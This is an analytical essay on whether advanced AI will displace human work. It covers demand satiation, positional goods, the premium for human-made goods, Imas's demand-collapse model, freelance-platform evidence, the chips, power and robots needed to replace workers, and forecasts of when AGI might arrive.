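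If an hour of work buys five times what it did in 1930, a worker could earn what a 47-hour week bought then in under ten hours. Few people work so little. Some can't, because employers offer few ten-hour jobs and rents have risen along with incomes. But most people also want things their grandparents didn't have, and competition for status explains only part of this. Inventions also keep adding to what Keynes called absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have. A person with pneumonia, for example, wants antibiotics whether or not the neighbours have them, but nobody could buy them in 1930.

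### Why cheaper goods first create jobs and then remove them

Demand for a single product can level off even if wants in general never do. The economist James Bessen traced this pattern in American cotton textiles, steel and cars over two centuries. During the nineteenth century, machines took over about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew. Cloth had been so expensive that most people owned very few clothes, and when the price fell they bought far more. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had full wardrobes, curtains and upholstery, so they bought little more cloth when prices fell further. Productivity kept rising, so the mills needed fewer workers. Employment in steel and cars later rose and fell in the same way.

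The price elasticity of demand matters here. It is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose a mill's 1,000 workers make a million yards of cloth a year at $1 a yard. Their productivity doubles, and competition halves the price. If the elasticity is ε, sales grow by a factor of 2^ε. Each yard now takes half the labour, so employment changes by a factor of 2^(ε−1).

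| Elasticity | Yards sold | Customers' total spending | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.83 million | $1.41 million | 1,414 |
| 1 | 2 million | $1 million | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 million | $0.71 million | 707 |

OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) relies on the first row when it argues that lower costs may raise demand enough for employment in an industry to grow. Bessen's history shows that this growth can last for generations and then stop. It also depends on people still doing some of the work, because if a machine does the whole job, employment is zero however elastic demand is.

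Artificial light is a popular example of satiation. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas notes that its real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, and that nobody uses 40,000 times as much light. But one of his readers replied that consumption per person had risen about 13,000-fold. If that's right, people bought far more light but spent only about a third as much on it, which left them money for other things. Total demand could therefore keep growing forever, even if one market after another became satiated.

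### What machines can't multiply

In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on how one's share compares with other people's. Only a tenth of pupils can be in the top tenth of their class, however good the teaching. Location is similar. Suppose a hundred families bid for ten flats beside a park, each offering a third of its income. If machines double everyone's income, the rents double and the same ten families move in.

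Some people care about rank enough to give up a lot for it. In a survey that Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published in 1998, about half the respondents said they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Far fewer cared about having more holiday than other people. The choices were hypothetical, and people might choose differently with real money. But those who meant it want to earn more than others, which machines can't make possible for everybody at once. New hobbies and games can ease the problem a little, since someone who is mediocre at tennis may be the best chess player in the village.

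Ordinary goods also depend on scarce resources such as land. *A serious consideration of what a post AGI economy and labor market might look like*, by the blogger Gijs, cites estimates from Google's Gemini that labour takes 35 to 45% of an artisan bakery's revenue. Free robot labour would therefore cut the price of a $15 loaf to about $8 at best. Robots further up the supply chain could cut it again, but the bakery would still need land for its wheat and its shop.

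### Could work that only people can do employ most of us?

Some things are valuable because a person made or did them. A machine might write a better wedding speech than the bride's father, but the guests would rather hear his. Gijs reports that Imas has argued that paid work could shift towards services in which human contact is part of the product, as it once shifted from farms to factories. His evidence includes an experiment in which people were less willing to pay for mass-produced goods, and even less willing if AI had created them.

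Such a premium would let people earn more than the cost of replacing them with computing power, because a perfect copy of their work would not satisfy the customer. In *The Handmade Effect* (2015), Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer found that people paid 17% more on average for handmade gifts for someone they loved. When the gift was for a more distant acquaintance, they were no keener to buy a handmade one than a machine-made one.

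If a 17% premium were typical, it would not support much of a wage. Suppose a scarf needs $10 of wool and a machine adds $10 of work, so a machine-made scarf costs $20. A customer who pays 17% more for a handmade one pays $23.40, which leaves the knitter $13.40. If the machine's work then falls to $1, the machine-made scarf costs $11, the handmade one sells for $12.87, and the knitter gets $2.87. A percentage premium shrinks as the machine-made price falls. Knitters could make a living only from customers who pay a fixed extra sum for handmade work or who refuse the machine-made version.

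Such customers exist, since people already hire tailors and pay to hear live music. Gijs also points to Starbucks, which has reversed some of its automation and recently reported strong results. But Starbucks refurbished its stores too, so it is hard to say how much the baristas contributed. Gijs doubts there would be enough demand to employ everyone. If thousands of people who lost their jobs opened bakeries, the price of sourdough would fall until many of them gave up. And if a robot bakery sold equally good bread for $7, Gijs might not be willing to pay double for a loaf made by a person.

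Whether this kind of work could employ most people depends on how much of their income customers spend on it. If 80% of people live off it and it receives 10% of all spending, their average pay is 0.10 / 0.80, or one eighth of the average income. That would be very low today. In an economy ten times as rich, it would be 1.25 times today's average income, enough to live on if rents had not risen as well. So this work could support most people, but only with enormous growth or a large shift in spending. Critics of Imas cast doubt on such a shift, replying that people haven't spent much of their extra income on human performers as they have got richer.

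Human time also limits what people can have, however wealthy they become, because an hour of a person's attention takes an hour of that person's life. If everyone wanted fifteen hours a week of other people's work, everyone would on average have to supply fifteen hours. We could not all have full-time human assistants, because each assistant would want one too.

### When nobody can afford what the machines make

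The opposite worry is that automation destroys the incomes that buy its output. Imas illustrates this with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only ten of each a day, while the workers spend everything they earn. When nets that need no crew replace the fishermen, the fishermen go to work in the coconut groves, and everyone can buy cheaper fish. Then someone invents a coconut harvester, and the workers earn nothing. The owners still want only 200 items a day between them, so machines that could produce 10,000 stand idle.

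This is how unmet wants can coexist with idle supply. The machines work and the workers are hungry, but the workers can't pay an owner to run the nets. They could fish for one another by hand if they had access to the sea and the trees, but if the owners control those too, hunger alone won't lead to any fishing.

Imas turns the island into a small model in which firms produce only what customers will buy. Let L be labour's share of income. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents, so the average for the whole economy is

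m = 0.9L + 0.2(1 − L).

People also buy a certain amount, B, whatever their current income. Output then has to satisfy Y = B + mY, which gives

Y = B / (1 − m).

Before AGI, L is 60% and B is 38, so m is 0.62 and output is 38 / 0.38, or 100. After AGI, L is 5% and prices have fallen by 30%, but B rises only to 40 because people are nearly satiated. This makes m 0.235 and output 40 / 0.765, or about 52. Output falls by 48% even though the economy could produce far more than before.

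The result depends heavily on how much more people buy when prices fall. With Imas's other numbers, the formula gives the lowest share of income that labour can receive before output drops below 100:

| Rise in B | Lowest labour share that keeps output at 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 5% (his example) | 57% |
| 25% | 46% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 6% |

Imas concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy, partly because labour's share of income would have to collapse first. But in his own example, a fall from 60% to 56% would be enough. There are better reasons to doubt the shrinking scenario, and they concern its assumptions. He thinks people will keep finding new things to want, as they did with air conditioning and foreign travel, and rich owners might spend a great deal on living longer.

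The model also leaves out what happens to the money that owners save. Normally, heavy saving pushes interest rates down until businesses borrow the money and invest it, and spending on new machines is also a form of demand. Imas therefore adds investment in a second version. To keep output at 100 after the same fall in labour's share, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50%. If interest rates can't fall far enough for that to happen, output drops to about 37. Rates may not have to fall so far, since companies that expected AI to keep improving might be eager to invest, though they would still want some prospect of customers.

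### Who receives the income

In this model, wages matter only because they go to people who spend them, so a dividend would have the same effect. If labour's share fell to 5% and a public fund paid former workers another 52% of national income, current and former workers would together receive 57%. Output would stay at 100, provided they spent dividends as readily as wages. Giving each worker a share in the nets would be enough on the island.

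Imas favours a fund of this kind, which would own part of the country's capital and pay everyone a return. He prefers it to a tax on AI companies because it would not discourage investment. He would forbid people to sell their stakes, so that nobody could be cheated out of their only income. His model is Alaska's Permanent Fund, which usually pays a dividend of between one and two thousand dollars a year, so a fund that replaced wages would have to be many times larger.

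Too little saving can also hurt an economy. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save part of their wages for old age, and their savings pay for the country's machines and buildings. Longer-lasting software creates a boom for programmers, then leaves them with less to do. Wages fall, so the young save less and the stock of machines and buildings shrinks. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then sinks to 4.2% below where it began. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. Wider ownership could help both this economy, which needs more saving, and the island, which needs more spending, because it gives people an income to spend and an asset to keep.

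### What clients on freelance platforms are buying

Freelance platforms can show changes in demand early, because clients who no longer need a person can stop posting jobs. *Work at the Frontier*, published by OpenAI and Upwork in November 2026, concludes that demand is shifting and that AI-related projects are larger. The study compares job posts that mention AI with others in the same line of work and the same month, using prices and hours up to April 2026. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main figures. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related posts, but hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

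So AI-related projects involve more work, at nearly the same rate of pay. The comparison can't show whether AI causes this, since companies with big projects may be more likely to ask for AI. It also can't show whether total demand for freelancers has grown or shrunk, because it only compares one kind of post with another.

Both companies would like a reassuring answer. OpenAI sells technology that may be replacing freelancers, and Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers. They are also business partners. OpenAI's *Upwork puts AI to work, uniting team members, operations and product development* describes Upwork as an "OpenAI shop", and Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, mentions a joint scheme for AI training certificates. The figures may still be accurate, but other data should carry more weight.

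In most of the other data, demand fell for work that AI can do. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* covers a study of 1.4 million job posts. After ChatGPT came out, posts for easily automated work fell by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. *Winners and losers of generative AI* sorted posts into 116 groups of skills. Demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20 to 50% below its expected trend, and demand rose only for skills that AI complements or doesn't affect.

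Small jobs appear to be disappearing fastest, judging by more recent figures in Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026) and, for the Polish platform Useme, Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu*.

| Platform | How many | How large |
|---|---|---|
| Upwork | Job posts down 19.1% in the first half of 2026; entry-level posts down 29.3% | Record spending per client |
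| Fiverr | Buyers down 27% in a year | Spending per buyer up 12.9% |
| Useme, copywriting | Contracts down 12% in a year | Median value up 22% |
| Useme, graphic design | Contracts up 4% in a year | Median value up 18% |

The averages in the right-hand column can rise even when total spending falls, because losing small jobs raises the average. Suppose clients post eight jobs at $100 and two at $1,000. If AI takes over six of the small ones, the average job rises from $280 to $550 while total spending falls from $2,800 to $2,200. Something like this seems to have happened at Fiverr, where the two figures together imply that total spending fell by about 18%. At Upwork, the total fell by only about 4%, to $966 million in the second quarter of 2026, so most of the change there was a shift towards larger projects.

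One category of work, generative AI and creative production, resembles cotton cloth in its early years. Upwork (2026) reports that contracts in this category rose by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%, so total earnings grew by about 65%.

The best independent study of Upwork offers evidence on the premium for human work. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They measured how well freelancers' personal qualities (education, experience and reputation) and hourly rates each predicted how often clients hired them. After ChatGPT's release, personal qualities became about 7.8% less important as predictors in the work most exposed to AI, relative to unexposed work, and price became about 1.1% more important. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers.

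Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile only as it stood in March 2026, and their data exclude anyone who had closed their account by then, so they may have missed some of the people AI hurt most. The changes are modest but were largest at the end of the period. They suggest that business clients who buy text or code increasingly treat freelancers as largely interchangeable. Someone choosing a therapist or a wedding singer may behave quite differently, and freelance platforms provide little evidence about such choices.

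## How much computing power and how many robots would it take, and when might that come?

The supply reading requires enough machines as well as capable ones. The world has about 3.5 billion workers, so a rough way to estimate what is needed is to work out how much computing power matches one worker's brain and how many robots would have to do the physical work.

### One chip for every worker

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating the answer. The method he trusts most counts the signals that cross the connections between nerve cells, perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second to match the brain. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not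 that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are necessary at under 10%.

Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Akash Network, which sells cloud computing. That is almost exactly 10¹⁵, so one chip per worker means 3.5 billion chips. But a chip can run for all 168 hours of the week and a full-time worker puts in about 40. If the work can wait for a free chip, the number falls to

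3.5 billion × 40 / 168 ≈ 0.83 billion.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. On Carlsmith's middle figure, 20 million H100s running around the clock could do the work of 84 million people, or 2.4% of the world's workers.

The number of chips determines how much electricity is needed. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips because of cooling and other equipment, so each chip needs up to about 1.4 kilowatts. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* reports that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, which implies an average world supply of about 3,160 gigawatts.

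| Operations a second to match one worker | H100s needed, running all week | Compared with chips sold by end of 2025 | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 8.3 million | 0.4 times | 12 GW (0.4% of world supply) |
| 10¹⁵ | 830 million | 42 times | 1,170 GW (37%) |
| 10¹⁷ | 83 billion | 4,200 times | 117,000 GW (37 times world supply) |

So the range that Carlsmith finds plausible runs from needing fewer chips than the world already has to needing more than it could power. Newer chips reduce the power needed a little. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2025, which Epoch converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the chips in the middle row would need about 30% of the world's electricity. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* describes an International Energy Agency scenario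 in which all data centres together reach 3% in 2030.

An H100 chip costs about $25,000, according to Epoch AI. If it lasts five years and does the work of 4.2 people, it costs about $1,190 per worker per year, and electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour adds about $290. Servers and buildings might double the total, which would still be far below a salary in a rich country. If the work needed 10¹⁷ operations a second, these costs would be a hundred times higher, and few office workers would be worth replacing.

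### How quickly the chips are coming

The stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so chipmakers added the equivalent of about 13 million H100s that year. Epoch AI finds that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued, the year-end stock would equal about 53 million H100s in 2026, 137 million in 2027, 345 million in 2028, and 866 million in 2029. By the middle figure, the world would have a chip for every worker within little more than three years.

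Epoch expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and finds that chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. For new capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending must therefore rise by a factor of 2.5 / 1.3, or 1.9, every year, reaching about $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch doubts that growth on anything like this scale can last unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. If annual additions instead stayed at their 2026 level of about 33 million, the total would take another 23 years to reach 830 million, and most of today's chips would have worn out long before then.

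Electrical power is another limit. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide as of mid-2026, and that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend holds. Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably manage that, because electricity is cheap compared with the chips it runs. But 100 gigawatts is less than a tenth of the power required in the middle row.

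### Why the brain may be the wrong yardstick

A machine may need far less computing power than it would take to match the brain, because it needn't do a job the way a brain does. Carlsmith's methods are meant to find an amount that is sufficient, which may be well above the minimum. A pocket calculator, for example, is better at addition than any bookkeeper and uses a minute fraction of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Much of a bookkeeper's brain is also busy with balance, vision and breathing, which aren't what the bookkeeper is hired to do.

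The estimate may also be too low. Carlsmith assumes that memory and the links between chips never slow down the arithmetic, but in practice they often do. An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory, so a language model that serves one person at a time leaves most of the chip idle. AI companies avoid this by serving many users at once. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* compares brains and computers by how fast they pass messages between their parts. On that measure, it rates the brain as between one and thirty times as powerful as Sequoia, then the best supercomputer. Sequoia could perform nearly 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so even the low end of this comparison suggests a machine many times larger than an H100.

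Neither approach includes the computation needed to create the software. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that took about a billion times as many operations to train as it needs to classify one picture. A company can train a system once and then run as many copies as it has chips for, so the computation used in training matters less as the number of copies grows. But the hardware needed to run a human-level system isn't enough to create one.

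We can also count the text that models produce, which avoids any comparison with brains. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how many tokens a second the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate with Kimi K2.6, a leading open model. Those chips made up about 40% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025. The more input the model has to process, the less output the chips can generate. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input, that falls to 6 billion, and with 128,000, which is closer to what a long agent task needs, it falls to 500 million.

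For comparison, Epoch estimates that Meta's employees each used about a million output tokens a day in one recent month, assuming 25,000 tokens of input per 1,000 of output. If all 3.5 billion workers used that much, the world would need

3.5 billion × 1 million / 86,400 ≈ 40 billion tokens a second,

about seven times what these chips could supply. Epoch expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, which would close the gap by the middle of 2027. With the longest inputs the gap is 81-fold and would close two years later.

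These dates are much sooner than one might expect, but the calculation suggests only that if a model about the size of Kimi K2.6 could do office work unaided, a shortage of chips wouldn't delay its spread for very long. Kimi K2.6 itself can't do most of the jobs. Meta's staff also used those tokens to help with their work, and a system that replaced them might need many times more.

Competing uses for computing power could still delay it. Epoch's rough indicators show demand for tokens growing about tenfold a year, three times as fast as supply, and the price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. Better designs help because newer hardware has faster memory and connections as well as more raw computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run agents therefore grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

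### A billion robots

Computers can't fix a roof. In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics counts 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new ones. Suppose the physical half of the world's work needs a billion robots, a deliberately round number. The time this takes at a steady growth rate r is

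t = ln(1,000 / 5) / ln(1 + r).

| Yearly growth in the number of robots | Years to a billion | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 61 | 2087 |
| 30% | 20 | 2045 |
| 100% | 7.6 | 2033 |

The industry itself forecasts nothing like the last row. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that the federation expects installations to rise about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

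A billion robots like today's could not supply everything people demand either. Among new industrial robots, 59% move parts or tend other machines and 16% weld or solder, mostly from a fixed position. Robots that work outside factories are fewer, but their numbers are growing faster. The International Federation of Robotics counts almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, up 24%, and nearly half of them carry goods.

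Humanoid robots, the kind that Musk and others expect to do general work, have barely begun to sell. About 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to Taralej's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, a Bulgarian news report on the federation's figures. Some of those only collect data for training AI models, and carmakers testing humanoids typically have fewer than ten. Bank of America forecasts deliveries of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million humanoids by 2030.

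Makers' plans are bolder than that. Tesla said in January 2026 that it would convert a car production line in California to make its Optimus robot, and that it aims eventually to make a million a year. But Musk has warned that nearly every part of Optimus is new and has no existing supply chain. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid at $20,000. A billion robots at that price would cost $20 trillion, roughly a sixth of a year's world output. The world could afford this over ten years if the robots can do the work.

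If Bank of America's 1.2 million is a yearly figure and sales double every year after 2030, the total number sold would pass a billion in about 2039. Factories would then be making 500 million robots a year, more than five times the world's present output of cars and trucks. But if each robot lasts ten years, replacing the old ones would take only 100 million a year. Few investors would build factories knowing that four-fifths of their capacity would soon be unused, so growth would probably slow well before the total reached a billion.

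A billion may also be the wrong number. While robots are this slow, replacing one person could take more than one of them. But a warehouse designed for robots needs fewer of them than one designed for people, and a machine that isn't shaped like a person can replace many workers, as a combine harvester does the work of dozens of farmhands.

### What the forecasts ask

Forecasts of when AI will match people are mostly about ability and don't cover how long it takes to build the machines. AI Impacts, the group behind the comparison with Sequoia, has run the largest surveys. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do the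 whole job by the same standard. For both questions, it told researchers to consider what is feasible, whether or not anybody adopts it, and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that occupations would be fully automated by 2116.

These answers are very hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. If anything, machines should master every occupation first, since some tasks aren't part of anyone's job. Yet the researchers' answers put occupations 69 years after tasks. The wording probably leads people to picture different things. "Every task" may make them think of a list of test problems, while "every occupation" may make them think of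 surgeons, plumbers and head teachers, including all the miscellaneous duties of those jobs. The survey also asked about particular occupations before it asked about all of them, which may have encouraged people to look for the one hardest to automate.

Whatever the cause, a difference in phrasing moved the date by more than two generations, so neither year is a very reliable prediction. Both are also unstable, since the same questions had produced 2060 and 2164 a year earlier. AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026, but its responses date from December 2024, before most of the systems people now cite as evidence of AGI.

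*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports predictions from a panel of experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

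This condition makes the forecast date earlier. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of AGI this century, and thinks it equally likely to come before or after 2050 if it does, puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so that forecaster's even-odds date is later than 2050. But the institute warns that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

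The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, starts from a much narrower milestone, an AI that can take over the coding work of a leading AI company. *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025, places that milestone in 2027. In the scenario, AI systems then speed up AI research, and the remaining abilities follow quickly.

| Forecast | What machines must be able to do | Physical work included? | Date |
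|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2023, tasks | Every task, better and more cheaply | Yes | 2047 |
| AI Impacts 2023, occupations | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Yes | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | 2050, if before 2100 |
| *AI 2027* | The coding work of a leading AI company | No | 2027, in a scenario |

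The institute's experts leave out physical work but still give a later date than the researchers who were asked about every task. We would expect the opposite, because robots still have trouble fitting parts together, while AI already writes much of the world's new software. The experts' date may be later because AI must beat nearly all professionals in every field, or because a majority of the panel must agree that it has. So we can't tell from the dates alone how much delay forecasters expect from physical work.

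### Will AI speed up its own development?

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what happens after AI can do most AI research. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimates that METR's time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. The best models reached about 16 hours in spring 2026. Seven doublings from there would give a horizon of about 2,000 hours, or one working year, and fourteen would give about 130 working years, the size of a large research programme.

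Suppose the next doubling takes four months. If AI speeds up research, each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. If ideas get harder to find or money runs short, each might take 10% longer.

| | Each doubling 10% quicker | Constant | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year | 21 months | 28 months | 38 months |
| 130 working years | 31 months | 56 months | 112 months |

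The three assumptions differ by less than a year and a half for year-long tasks and by nearly seven years for the largest projects, and the gap keeps widening as tasks get longer. In the left-hand column, any number of doublings takes at most 4 / 0.1, or 40 months, so a forecaster who assumes even a slight acceleration expects extraordinary systems before 2030. The arithmetic can't show whether the acceleration is real, and the horizons come mostly from software tasks, which are the easiest for AI to learn from.

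Physical work also limits how much faster research can help. Someone still has to test a better robot hand on real cups and shirts, and a factory has to make it. Kokotajlo's group thinks very capable AI would organise this quickly. In its scenario, converted factories make a million robots a month. If production stayed at that rate, making a billion would take about 83 years.

But AI could change the outlook without making the number of robots double every year. If the number grew by 30% a year instead of 9%, it would reach a billion about 41 years sooner. Going from 30% to yearly doubling would save only about another 12 years.
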